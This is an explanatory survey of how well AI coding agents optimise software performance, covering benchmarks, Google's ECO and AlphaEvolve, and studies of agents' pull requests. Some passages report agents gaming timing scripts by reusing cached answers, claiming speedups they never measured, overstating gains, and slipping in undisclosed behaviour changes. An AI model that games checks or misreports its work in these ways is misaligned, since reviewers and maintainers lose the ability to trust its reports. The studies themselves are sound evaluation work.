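Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, found that the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in an agent's score. They also found that, for eight agents evaluated on both GSO and SWE-fficiency, the two rankings differed on which agent was better in 9 of the 28 pairs.

The experts' own speedups aren't always reproducible either. Chen and colleagues retimed the experts' changes in three rounds on four types of Google Cloud machine.

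| Benchmark | Tasks | Expert's version faster every time | Expert's version met the benchmark's own entry rule every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf has the most serious problem. Its experts' changes cut running time by a median of only 0.03%, probably because ordinary unit tests barely exercise the code that the developer made faster. On many of its tasks, an agent could match the expert without changing the code. The experts' median cuts on the other two benchmarks are much larger, at 54% on GSO and 56% on SWE-fficiency. GSO loses so many tasks mainly because it requires each selected test to run about 1.2 times as fast on every machine.

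### Scores in 2026

The early gap has since narrowed considerably. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent profiling data and has it keep improving its code after the first success. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, PerfAgent matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO's tasks, compared with 19.6% for the OpenHands agent using the same model. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, a random sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, it matched the expert on 74%, compared with 26% for OpenHands. These figures use GSO's threshold of 0.95 for both benchmarks and exclude solutions that relied on cheating.

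GSO is harder partly because its workloads are hidden, so an agent cannot succeed by tuning the code for one script. Its expert changes are also larger, with a median of 140 lines compared with 20 in SWE-fficiency-Lite. In 59% of GSO's tasks, the expert changed code in a language other than Python, such as C, compared with 12% in SWE-fficiency-Lite.

Chen and colleagues pooled the results of ten public entries, using data up to April 2026. They examined 450 tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency where the expert's gain was stable. At least one entry matched or beat the expert on 384 of these tasks (85%), and at least one improved on the original program on 449. No single agent did this well. If ten agents each matched the expert on 17.5% of tasks, independently of one another, at least one would succeed on about 85% of tasks. Real agents tend to succeed on the same tasks, so their individual rates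 were probably higher than 17.5%.

Two other benchmarks from 2026 give much lower figures. *SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) uses 102 expert optimisations from the Python data libraries pandas, scikit-learn and xarray. It times each program on several inputs and counts only changes that clearly exceed the timing noise. *JETO-Bench* (Etemadi and Su, 2026) tests agents on 91 performance problems from Java projects.

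| Benchmark | Agent and model | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | PerfAgent with GPT-5.1 | 39.2% | At least 95% of the expert's speedup |
| SWE-fficiency-Lite | PerfAgent with GPT-5.1 | 74% | At least 95% of the expert's speedup |
| SWE-Opt | OpenCode with GPT-5.2 | 14.7% | Measurable change in running time |
| SWE-Opt | OpenCode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | Measurable change in running time |
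| SWE-Opt | OpenCode with Gemini 3.1 Flash | 17.6% | Measurable change in running time |
| JETO-Bench | OpenHands with GPT-5-mini | 14.3% | Equivalent to the developer's fix |
| JETO-Bench | OpenHands with GLM-5.1 | 9.9% | Equivalent to the developer's fix |
| JETO-Bench | OpenHands with Mimo-pro-2.5 | 9.9% | Equivalent to the developer's fix |

SWE-Opt's definition of success is generous because it counts any measurable change, even a slowdown. The experts' versions measurably improved performance on 93.1% of the same tasks, though Sarıkayak and colleagues chose the tasks because experts had improved them. The agents' code passed the correctness tests on 84% to 94% of tasks, so most of it was correct but no faster.

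Sarıkayak and colleagues also had the three models in the table, plus Kimi K2.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, write a single patch without exploring the project. Even when the prompt contained the files the expert had edited, only 2% to 13% of tasks showed a measurable change. GPT-5.2's measurable changes made the programs slower on average, with a mean speedup of 0.69x.

JETO-Bench has a stricter definition. Etemadi and Su read each patch and accepted it only if it applied essentially the same optimisation as the developer's, so a different fix that was just as fast would count as a failure. They could not easily use timing instead, because few of the projects have tests that show the speedup. Of the 102 developer fixes they could run, only 19 made a test measurably faster, and 6 of those also had another test that ran slower.

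All the models in the table are older than the best ones available in December 2026, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

### When a model has a different idea from the developer

Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025), in *An Experimental Study of Real-Life LLM-Proposed Performance Improvements*, examined what models change and how much those changes improve performance. They took 65 optimisations from four Java projects (Kafka, Netty, Presto and RoaringBitmap) and gave the code from before each optimisation to OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some prompts also included a description of the problem, the benchmark code or both. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 1,560 attempts.

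| Stage | Attempts left | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled and passed the unit tests, after repairs if needed | 964 | 62% |
| Also ran in the timing benchmark | 809 | 52% |
| More than 5% faster than the original | 519 | 33% |
| More than 50% faster than the original | 273 | 18% |

Of the 809 patches that the researchers could time, 31% made no substantial difference and 5% made the program slower. Overall, the developers' versions were faster than the models'.

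About two thirds of the AI-generated patches addressed the same problem as the developer's patch. The median speedup was 2.18x for patches that matched the developer's solution, 1.15x for those that addressed the same problem differently, and 1.01x for those that tried an unrelated idea.

In one Presto task, the program removed repeated items from arrays, and building a hash set made it slow on very short ones. The developer added a special case for arrays of at most two items, which made the program 12.86x faster on the benchmark. A model given a description of the problem wrote practically the same special case and reached 12.18x. With only the benchmark code, one attempt used nested loops for arrays of up to 16 items and reached 8.01x. Another changed the algorithm for arrays without duplicates instead of handling short arrays, which slowed the program to 0.92x its original speed.

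Original ideas from AI models occasionally worked well. In Kafka, a developer had achieved a gain of 1.28x by splitting a lock, which makes parts of a program take turns, into several smaller ones. Gemini's version sometimes avoided taking the lock at all, for a gain of 8.81x.

The study's design may understate the value of the models' own ideas. Yi and colleagues included only tasks on which the developer's idea had worked, and timed every patch on the benchmark configuration that most favoured the developer's version. A patch that sped up some other part of the program would have scored about 1x. The results are therefore good evidence that models often miss a known bottleneck, but weaker evidence that their own ideas are useless.

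How much the model knows about the problem makes a big difference. On another Presto task, the developer let the program skip a slow calculation, which made the benchmark about 145,000 times faster. The two models gained at most 4% when they had only the problem description, only the benchmark, or neither. Given both the description and the benchmark, o4-mini made it about 104,000 times faster and Gemini about 118,000 times faster.

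### Why agents fall short

Agents often edit the wrong code. On SWE-fficiency, they chose the wrong file or function about 71% of the time, according to OpenHands. In JETO-Bench, GPT-5-mini edited the wrong place on 22% of tasks and produced no patch on another 36%, mostly because it failed to locate the problem. The only task all three models solved required only deleting an unnecessary sort in Keycloak, a login system.

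Agents can fail even when they have the right location. SWE-Opt's task descriptions name the function to speed up, but agents still rarely made it measurably faster. On 27% of JETO-Bench tasks, GPT-5-mini edited the right place but failed to produce an equivalent fix.

Deng and colleagues found that many agents also tend to stop as soon as a patch passes the tests and shows some speedup, even if much more is possible. They are prone to making shallow edits to Python code when the program spends most of its time in the compiled code underneath. Python's built-in profiler makes this mistake more likely because it cannot measure where time is spent inside that code.

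Some agents never check whether their change helped. *Merged, Not Measured* cites an experiment on 81 performance bugs in .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, in which an agent's success rate rose from 3% to 20% when it had to benchmark its own fix. Similarly, *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), which covers scientific and other performance-critical code, reports that agents did worse when they no longer received a speed score for their attempts. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* found that human developers, like agents, seldom gave measurements for their performance changes.

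### What profilers and longer runs change

PerfAgent addresses these failures in three ways. A profiler checks 100 times a second which function is running, including functions in compiled code, and a language model summarises the results for the agent. After each patch, the system runs the tests that the change could affect and returns any errors to the agent. If the patch works, the agent is told the speedup, gets a new profile and tries again, up to five times in total. The system keeps the fastest correct version.

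Deng and colleagues tested the parts separately with GPT-5.1. The loop in the second row gives the agent only the running time after each attempt.

| Version | Matched the expert on GSO | Matched the expert on SWE-fficiency-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6% | 26% |
| Loop with timing | 29.4% | 46% |
| Loop with timing and tests | 20.6% | 46% |
| Loop with timing and profiler | 34.4% | 57% |
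| Loop with all three (PerfAgent) | 39.2% | 74% |

The profiler helped on both benchmarks. Tests alone did not, and the GSO result was nine tasks lower with them, though some of that drop may be chance. Tests seem to help mainly when the profiler leads the agent to attempt more ambitious changes, which are easier to get wrong. Repetition doesn't explain all of the difference between OpenHands and the simple loop, because the loop runs on a different agent.

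In one GSO task, the agent had to speed up a numpy function that replaces text in every item of an array. Its first two attempts added shortcuts around the existing code and achieved speedups of 1.40x and 2.36x. Profiling showed that most of the time still went to creating a separate object for each item, so the agent wrote a dedicated C routine, which raised the speedup to 5.56x. After profiling again, it removed a repeated length calculation and reached 5.87x. The system discarded the fifth attempt, which was slightly slower. On the same task, OpenHands stopped at the first shortcut it found.

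Telling an agent how to use a profiler is less effective than running one for it. With only written instructions, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 16.7% of GSO tasks, no better than OpenHands, and on 44% of SWE-fficiency-Lite tasks. PerfAgent's benefit also depends on the model. It raised the open model Kimi-K2 from 3.9% to only 5.9% on GSO, because Kimi-K2 struggled to act on the profile.

Feedback was also a better use of money than repeated attempts. With five runs per GSO task and the hidden tests used to pick the best result, OpenHands matched the expert on 26.5% of tasks, at about $11 per task. PerfAgent reached 39.2% for under $3 without access to those tests. Doubling its budget on SWE-fficiency-Lite from $5 to $10 per task raised its success rate from 74% to 77%.

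The loop can also lead an agent to cheat. SWE-fficiency's script times the same work repeatedly, so a program can save its first answer and reuse it. When the simple loop reported average times, the agent seemed to match the expert on 62% of the tasks, but on only 44% once cheats were removed. Reporting only the first run's time reduced the number of cheats from 18 to 3.

A fresh session can find further gains after an agent has stopped. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PERFOPT-Bench*, tried this on two of their 12 deliberately slowed programs, using GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The first agent wrote a summary of what it had tried, and a second session continued from there. The program got faster in all eight trials, by factors of 1.02 to 2.48. This small pilot doesn't show whether the first agent would have found the same gains if told to continue.

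### Contests against many experts

A public contest is a tougher comparison than a single commit because many people have tried to improve the result. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as they can on eight GPUs. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 31x.

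Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person.

| Agent | Main change |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better distribution of training across GPUs, and control of connections that skip layers |
| Locus | Several steps of the error calculation combined in one kernel |
| Aster | Better memory access in a kernel |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

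These shallow to moderate changes tune or adapt known methods. None is as original as Muon, a training method that a person introduced in the third record and that developers later used to train large models such as Kimi K2. Station did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code ignored one of the settings.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Most recent human records are also modest, and if three quarters of them were, four picked at random would all be modest about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). It is also unclear how much the human partners contributed, how much computing the agents used and how many attempts failed. Modest changes are still valuable, since shallow and moderate ideas account for roughly 21x of the total 31x.

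Agents in the Prime Intellect search described earlier have since beaten the human record on a related task, again mostly by tuning and combining known methods.

AI's largest lead over human contestants is in hardware design. A prefetcher is the part of a processor that predicts which data a program will need and loads it from memory in advance. In the Fourth Data Prefetching Championship, entrants wrote prefetchers in C++ for a simulated processor. The winning human entry, BertiGO, made the processor 3.5% faster than the championship's baseline. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a design by AI agents that makes it 9.2% faster.

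Their system builds on DuoDiscover, an agent system from October 2026. One agent sets goals and assigns them to others, which write their own quick tests to filter out weak ideas because a full evaluation takes more than a day. Over about 13 days, the agents tried an estimated 19,800 designs on quick tests, submitted 1,521 for a longer simulation and produced 22 successive best designs for the full evaluation, or about one for every 900 tried.

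Kon and colleagues got their best design by halving the processor's caches during the search. With less space, loading the wrong data hurt performance more, so the agents had to find more accurate methods. The resulting design also outperformed the others on the full-size processor.

Overfitting is unlikely to explain the lead, because 479 of the 610 single-core test programs and nearly all of the four-core combinations were new to the agents. But the comparison was uneven, because the agents worked after the championship and could use ideas from earlier research, although the system rejected exact copies of the championship's eight published entries. Many of the design's components are variants of known prefetchers. Nobody has yet measured the gains on a real chip, only in simulations.

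## What happens to proposals under human review and in production

Benchmarks and simulations don't test whether another person will accept a software change or whether it will then work in production. At Google, about 46% of the changes that one AI system generated to fix three common inefficiencies passed both tests. Maintainers of open-source projects merged half of the performance fixes that coding agents submitted, or 57% excluding those still open. But when researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes, only 18 delivered the improvement.

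### How ECO finds and checks its changes

*ECO* (Lin, Maas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest published count of what happens to proposals under review and in production. It describes a Google system, also called ECO, that edits the C++ code running in the company's data centres. The system searches for small inefficiencies similar to ones Google's engineers have already fixed and repeats those fixes. It doesn't invent algorithms.

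1. Collecting patterns: ECO searches Google's old commits and internal newsletters for changes that made code faster. Experts sort these into categories, each with a type of wasteful code and its usual fix.
2. Profiling: Google's profiler regularly samples every running application to see which functions use the most processor time. ECO keeps functions that account for roughly 0.1% to 25% of an application's time, which leaves over 10 million candidates.
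3. Search: A model converts each function into a list of numbers, so that similar code gets similar numbers. For each known example of waste, ECO retrieves the 500 closest matches and ranks them.
4. Editing: A language model writes the change.
5. Tests: Google's build system runs every test that the change could affect. If one fails, the model can try a repair, and ECO drops the change if that fails too.
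6. Self-review: The model answers a checklist of questions about common mistakes in its own change.
7. Human review: An engineer responsible for that code accepts or refuses the change, as for any other change at Google.
8. Monitoring: As the new version spreads through the data centres, the profiler tracks its use of resources. Google can roll the change back if performance gets worse.

Without the profiling step, an LLM applied to all of Google's code would overwhelm reviewers with suggestions, most of them for code that rarely runs.

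Lin and colleagues report detailed results for three patterns. An unneeded copy occurs when a program duplicates a large object only to read it, and the fix is to read the original. A redundant map operation occurs when a program looks up the same key more than once in a map, a table that stores values under keys. The third pattern is failing to reserve space for a vector, a C++ list that grows as the program adds items. Each time a vector runs out of room, the program has to move everything to a larger block of memory, so reserving enough space at the start is faster.

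Older tools can find some of these cases with fixed rules. Clang-Tidy, a widely used checker, detected only one of six common forms of missing reservation, because its rule covers only very simple loops. ECO handled all six. In small benchmarks, the fixes saved between 0.4% and 13.8% of processor time.

### From 10,415 changes to about 15 rollbacks

| Outcome | Unneeded copies | Redundant map operations | Missing vector reservations |
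|---|---|---|---|
| Changes generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Landed in production code and stayed | 46.5% | 15.4% | 56.9% |
| Landed but later rolled back | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.12% |
| Failed automatic validation | 16.1% | 37.4% | 20.1% |
| Refused by reviewers | 35.8% | 46.6% | 22.9% |
| Dropped for other reasons | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.05% |

Human reviewers rejected more changes than the automatic checks did in all three categories. Of the changes that reviewers decided on, about 57% of the copy fixes, 25% of the map fixes and 71% of the vector fixes landed. Some rejections had nothing to do with correctness. A reviewer might doubt that the change would save anything, dislike its style or prefer to leave old code alone.

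The paper's best-known figure is that 99.5% of more than 6,400 landed commits did not cause a rollback. This is compatible with the table because the percentage counts only changes that landed. Those commits include other patterns besides the three discussed here. Across the three, ECO generated 10,415 changes, of which about 4,835 landed, and about 15 of those were rolled back. That is 0.3% of landed changes, even though more than half of the generated changes never landed. Tests and reviewers had removed most of the bad changes before they reached production.

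A low rollback rate is better evidence at Google than in most places because the profiler monitors the affected functions and raises an alert if they slow down. But a change that makes no difference doesn't trigger a rollback, so 99.5% is not the share of changes that made software faster. The total saving is better evidence of usefulness. Lin and colleagues put it at several hundred thousand "normalised" processor cores, a unit that adjusts for differences between machines.

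Lin and colleagues estimate that generating 10,000 commits would cost about $3,000 at the prices of a much newer and more expensive model than the one used. The estimate excludes reviewers' time, including the time spent on roughly 3,400 changes they rejected. Google treats that time as part of the normal review load.

### Mistakes by the model and by reviewers

All of the paper's evaluations used a version of Gemini Pro 1.0 fine-tuned on past performance fixes. Google has since moved ECO to newer models, so the table probably understates what such a system can do now.

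The old model's edits were mediocre. In one test, it tried to reproduce 48 past improvements to Google's code. Experts scored 960 of its attempts, giving 1 for a correct and useful edit, 0.5 for a partial success and 0 for a failure. The average score was between 0.34 and 0.53, depending on the prompt style. On three small benchmark programs, an expert achieved speedups of 3.59x, 1.22x and 1.82x, while the model's median speedup never exceeded 1.22x with any prompt. ECO was still worth running because it could cover far more code than the experts had time for.

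Map operations had the lowest success rate because they depend on subtle rules. Suppose a program records the lowest price seen for each product. If the product has no entry yet, the program stores the new price, and otherwise it stores the lower of the new and old prices. The model might simplify this by always storing the lower of the two. But in C++, reading a missing entry creates one with the value 0. If the first price is 5, the simplified program compares it with 0 and records 0 as the lowest price.

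Some of the model's changes also relied on a reference to an entry staying valid after the map changed, but some of Google's maps move their entries. Other changes treated a different data structure as a map, and some were correct but saved no time.

Reviewers made mistakes too. One rejected a change that reserved space for exactly two items, apparently because the number looked arbitrary, although a later line of the program required exactly two. In another case, ECO correctly removed a redundant map lookup, but the reviewer suggested using `try_emplace` instead. The team applied the reviewer's version, saw processor use rise sharply, and had to roll it back. The table implies only about two rollbacks of map changes, and this was probably one of them.

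Replacing a sorted map with an unsorted one is a small edit, but it is safe only if nothing depends on the order, as in the duplicate-finding example. Early models struggled to judge this because it often requires checking other parts of the code. ECO has also already handled many of the simple cases. The remaining ones involve larger changes, and the search now returns more code that only looks like a match, so Google has started using AI agents to filter the candidates before editing.

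### Agents' performance fixes in open-source projects

Most open-source projects lack Google's strict review process and good monitoring. *Merged, Not Measured*, from September 2026, follows 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents (Copilot, Codex, Devin, Cursor, Claude Code and Jules) submitted to 582 public projects. The researchers identified these fixes among 71,677 of the agents' pull requests, all opened by October 2025, using a text filter followed by labelling, first by language models and then by people.

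Maintainers had merged 625 of the 1,262 fixes and closed 480 without merging them, while 157 were still open. That is a merge rate of 57% among the fixes no longer open, or 50% overall.

| Agent | Closed fixes | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 408 | 73% |
| Claude Code | 51 | 73% |
| Jules | 15 | 73% |
| Copilot | 397 | 50% |
| Cursor | 89 | 42% |
| Devin | 145 | 30% |

These rates are a poor guide to which agent writes the best code, because the agents submit their work in different ways. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit pull requests from the account of the person running the agent, and that person merged 81% to 95% of the ones that were merged. Copilot, Devin and Jules submit them from bot accounts, so somebody else has to merge them.

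Operators who merge fixes themselves often leave little visible sign of review. Of the 306 fixes merged this way, 209 went in within an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment from a person. For example, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying sound, merged a fix from Codex after four minutes. The fix was supposed to save the results of a calculation and reuse them when the user zoomed in. The new code checked whether the saved results were still valid by comparing the current audio with a stored copy, but nothing ever stored that copy, so the program still repeated the calculation every time for decoded audio.

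Rejections are just as hard to interpret. In 61% of them, nobody gave a reason, and 37% closed within a day without any human comment. Only 8% of the rejection threads mention a regression or incorrect code as the reason, and 6% mention doubts about the benefit. Another 9% closed for inactivity, nearly all of them under Devin's automatic rule. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of rejections.

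When reviewers did question a speedup, they could catch problems that a benchmark would miss. In one project, Copilot cut a module's loading time from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing some slow imports until the program received its first "INIT" command. The maintainer pointed out that every session has such a command, so the program would still do all the work slightly later. In a graphics project, a reviewer asked what Copilot's new cache would save in practice, and Copilot replied that the gains were "much smaller than initially described".

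### Re-running rejected and merged fixes

The researchers reran two samples of the fixes to see whether they worked. The first was 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and 23 of them could run. An AI agent built the old and new versions and timed each three times on the same task. A claim held if the measured gain was at least half the claimed gain, so a claimed 2x speedup needed to reach at least 1.5x. If the description gave no number, the new version had to be at least 1.2x faster.

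The second sample was 30 merged fixes that had changed a test. The researchers timed these more carefully, running each version 12 times at each of three input sizes. They counted a fix as having delivered its speedup if the code was clearly at least 5% faster at the largest size and, where the fix's description gave a number, the measurements were consistent with it.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
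|---|---|---|
| Fixes that ran | 23 | 30 |
| Claim held, or improvement delivered | 6 | 18 |
| Faster, but short of the claim | 4 | 3 |
| No clear gain, slower or broken | 13 | 9 |

Thirteen of the rejected claims failed completely. In six cases the new code made the program slower, and in five it made no measurable difference. In one it crashed, and in the last it did not contain the described change. One of the six slower versions made a database query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. Another, for a calendar application, ran 25% slower and returned only half of the available time slots for one time zone.

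Some of the rejected fixes that ran faster were still faulty. One made a terminal program wait for a pause in the output before updating the screen. This cut updates by 75% when the output came in bursts, but steady output had no pauses, so the animation froze for four seconds.

Of the nine merged fixes that did not speed up the code by at least 5%, three made it slower. The results also depended on input size. One fix in the Java library java-util replaced a linear scan with a binary search. It was 9% slower with the four keys in the fix's own test but 4.8x faster with 600 keys.

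The researchers then generated extra tests for the changed lines and compared the two versions' outputs. They found differences in 24 of the 30 merged fixes. In ten of these fixes the differences were intended or harmless, but the other 14 changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. The java-util search, for example, could miss a key if the program had added the keys in descending order, a bug the project later fixed. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active. A faster formula for covariance, a statistical measure, lost so much precision on data with a large constant offset that its relative error reached 13%.

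In 10 of the 14 cases, the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was meant to handle. Some fixes both delivered the speedup and changed behaviour. Based on the totals alone, between 4 and 16 of the 30 merged fixes must have delivered the speedup without an unmentioned change in behaviour.

In the merged sample, 60% of the fixes worked, while only 26% of the rejected claims held. This is weak evidence that maintainers are good at spotting fixes that work, because the researchers chose, timed and judged the fixes differently in the two samples. The AI agent also had to invent the task for 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, and a poorly chosen task could hide a real gain.

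Neither sample represents agents' performance fixes in general. The rejected fixes all reported measurements, which most fixes do not. The merged fixes all changed a test, and they had to build easily and run without a network, graphics processor or database. These criteria favour small, self-contained changes, whose gains easily disappear when a compiler already does the same optimisation. The failure rate of 9 in 30 may therefore be higher than the rate for merged fixes overall. Even in a random sample, 18 successes out of 30 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 41% to 77%.

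### What predicts a merge

The best predictor of a merge was the share of earlier agent pull requests that the project had merged. Projects that had merged at most 40% of them accepted 33% of the new performance fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. Acceptance also varied with the project's history with the same agent. It was 37% in projects that had received no earlier pull requests from the agent, 31% in projects that had received some but merged none, and 70% in projects that had merged at least 20.

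In many of the projects that merge nearly everything, one person both runs the agent and merges its work. The earlier merge rate therefore partly measures that person's habits, so the pattern does not necessarily mean that success builds trust.

The share of changed lines that were deletions was the only measured property of the fixes themselves that consistently predicted merging. It was 26% in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, and the difference also appeared among fixes from each of the three largest agents and between fixes to the same project. With the other measured factors held constant, each additional ten percentage points was associated with about 1.3 times the odds of a merge. Maintainers seem to prefer fixes that replace slow code over fixes that add a cache or helper beside it. Testing whether the form of a fix affects its chance of being merged would require submitting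 the same optimisation in both forms.

Tests and measurements made no detectable difference to whether maintainers accepted a fix. Maintainers accepted 55% of the fixes that changed a test and 58% of those that did not. Attached measurements were slightly more common among rejected fixes than accepted ones, but this difference disappeared after accounting for which agent wrote the fix.

Some qualities of a good fix may be hard to capture in such statistics. The researchers showed a Claude Opus model 40 pairs of fixes with any sign of the outcome removed. Each pair had one merged and one rejected fix from the same project and agent. When choosing which fix it would merge, the model picked the merged one in 33 pairs. It most often objected to unnecessary complexity and exaggerated claims. However, some of these public pull requests could have been in its training data, and some merged fixes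 already contained corrections from reviewers, which would make them look better.

The study also compared agents, nearly all of them Devin, with people in five projects, this time including pull requests of every kind. The projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Much of this gap comes from people merging their own work without approval, which the agents could not do. Someone other than the author merged 39% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's. Once another person had approved a pull request, the merge rate was 95% for agents and 96% for people.

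A pull request can go unmerged even when the code change is acceptable. In crewAI, an open-source framework for building agents, Devin proposed deleting two lines that sent duplicate text to a language model. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later, a developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval within seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that.

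### How agents and people support their claims

Reviewers can judge a fix more easily if it comes with evidence. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (Peng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study from December 2025, compared 324 performance pull requests by agents with 83 by people. After excluding 50 that made no meaningful difference to performance, it found some form of validation in 45.7% of the agents' pull requests (128 of 280) and 63.6% of the people's (49 of 77).

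Agents and people also used different kinds of evidence to validate their changes. Among pull requests with validation, 67.2% of the agents' relied on reasoning about the code, compared with 44.9% of the people's. Benchmarks appeared in 25% of the agents' validated pull requests and 49% of the people's. Among all pull requests, including those without validation, reasoning was about equally common, at 31% for agents and 29% for people. Nearly the whole gap in validation rates comes from benchmarks, which supported about 11% of the agents' changes and 31% of the people's.

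An agent's argument for an optimisation can be correct without showing that the change would make a noticeable difference. For example, an agent might explain that joining strings one at a time copies the growing text at every step, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length, and that Java's `StringBuilder` avoids this. That is true, but the program may never join enough strings for anyone to notice.

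These figures count what people and agents wrote in their pull requests, so they miss any benchmark a developer ran but didn't mention and include any an agent reported but never ran. One agent claimed a speedup of 7,400x without including any benchmark code. The comparison is also uneven, because the agents' projects needed only 100 GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity), while the people's needed 500. Peng and colleagues describe the link between author type and the presence of validation as statistically significant but weak.

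Tests submitted with a performance fix may not check speed. In *Merged, Not Measured*, 37% of the agents' fixes changed a test, but only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. Among the merged fixes that the researchers re-ran, 28 had tests that could also run on the old, slow code. In 17 of those cases the tests passed on the old code, so they could not have detected the original problem.

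Copilot's fix for rsbuild, a tool for building web applications, added a test that required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.041 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass. A useful performance test should fail on the old code and pass on the new code, with enough margin for timing noise.

### AlphaEvolve in Google's infrastructure

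While ECO makes thousands of small changes, AlphaEvolve makes many attempts to improve one important piece of code. In May 2025, Novikov and colleagues reported several uses of AlphaEvolve at Google.

The largest saving came from Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while some of its processors are still free, and those processors then sit idle because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. If the job would use a share c of a machine's free processor capacity and a share m of its free memory, the machine's score is

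score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms favour machines on which the job would use similar shares of the free processor cores and memory. For example, suppose a job needs 4 cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 cores and 160 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg therefore prefers the first machine and keeps the second for jobs that need more memory per core.

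Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then deployed it in all its data centres and measured the effect again. It recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and by May 2025 it had been in production for over a year. The risk was fairly low because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad formula could waste capacity but not send a job to a machine without enough room.

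AlphaEvolve also sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken about 5% of that time. A third proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs). Mistakes in a chip are hard to fix after manufacture, so the new circuit had to pass verification that it still worked correctly before Google added it to the design of an upcoming TPU.

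In May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team reported that Google was using the system regularly in chip design. AlphaEvolve had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding which data to remove from a cache, work that used to take months. Google's large database system, Spanner, periodically reorganises its stored data, so it writes more data to storage than users send it. AlphaEvolve's new rules for this process cut the ratio of data written to data sent by 20%. Its ideas for compiler optimisations reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%.

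These reports contain less detail about checking than the account of Borg does. The 2026 update gives the gains for the cache rules, Spanner and the compiler, but not the tests behind them. Neither report gives the number of parts of Google's infrastructure that AlphaEvolve tried and failed to improve, the number of its infrastructure proposals that engineers rejected, or the number that Google later rolled back. Long use in production is good evidence that the Borg formula works, but successes alone are not enough to calculate what share of proposals survive.

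Customers' accounts have the same limitation. Google made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, and *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) collects accounts from early users. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, reports performance gains of 15% to 20% and says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. The payments company Klarna is unusual in giving the size of its search. It doubled the training speed of a large model after AlphaEvolve explored nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. As with Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs, this count does not imply a success rate of one in 6,000.

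## Whether a low success rate matters when checking is cheap

Failed proposals do no harm when an automatic check rejects nearly all of them, as searches like Klarna's suggest, because a computer can discard thousands of bad programs and keep the good one. With a looser check, a low success rate means most accepted proposals are bad, and people have to find the bad ones by hand.

### The argument that misses are harmless

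The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The model sometimes proposes a real improvement.
2. A check separates real improvements from false ones.
3. Each check costs little compared with the gain from an improvement.
4. A low success rate therefore costs only computing time.

AlphaEvolve's formula for Borg is enough to establish the first premise, so the dispute is about the other two.

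*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that proposed algorithms are easy to check in research on computer systems, such as networks and databases. Over a third of the papers at the field's leading conferences present an algorithm designed to improve performance. Researchers can run such an algorithm on typical workloads and measure the result. Correctness is often easy to check too, for instance by confirming that a load balancer has scheduled every task. The code that needs changing is usually short enough for a person to read, and each trial in a simulator takes few resources.

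They tested the idea on 11 tasks, mostly with OpenEvolve.

| Task | Result | Edits tried | Cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair faulty network counters | Repair score of 95%, against 86% for the published method | 300 | $10 |
| Copy data cheaply between clouds | Matched the published method | 100 | $5 |
| Spread a model's work across GPUs | Same balance, 2x or 5x faster (the paper gives both) | 300 | $10 |
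| Assign models to GPUs | 18.5% better than the published method | 70 | $5 |
| Reorder tables for language-model queries | Similar quality, 3x to 3.9x faster | 100 | $7 |
| Order database transactions | Matched the best method, and beat it by 20% or 34% under looser rules | 100 | $20 |
| Run jobs on cheap machines that may vanish | 7% higher savings on average | 400 | $20 |
| The same, across several regions | 26% cheaper than a hand-tuned baseline | 100 | $5 |
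| Skip parts of a model's attention calculation | 7% better | 100 | $15 |
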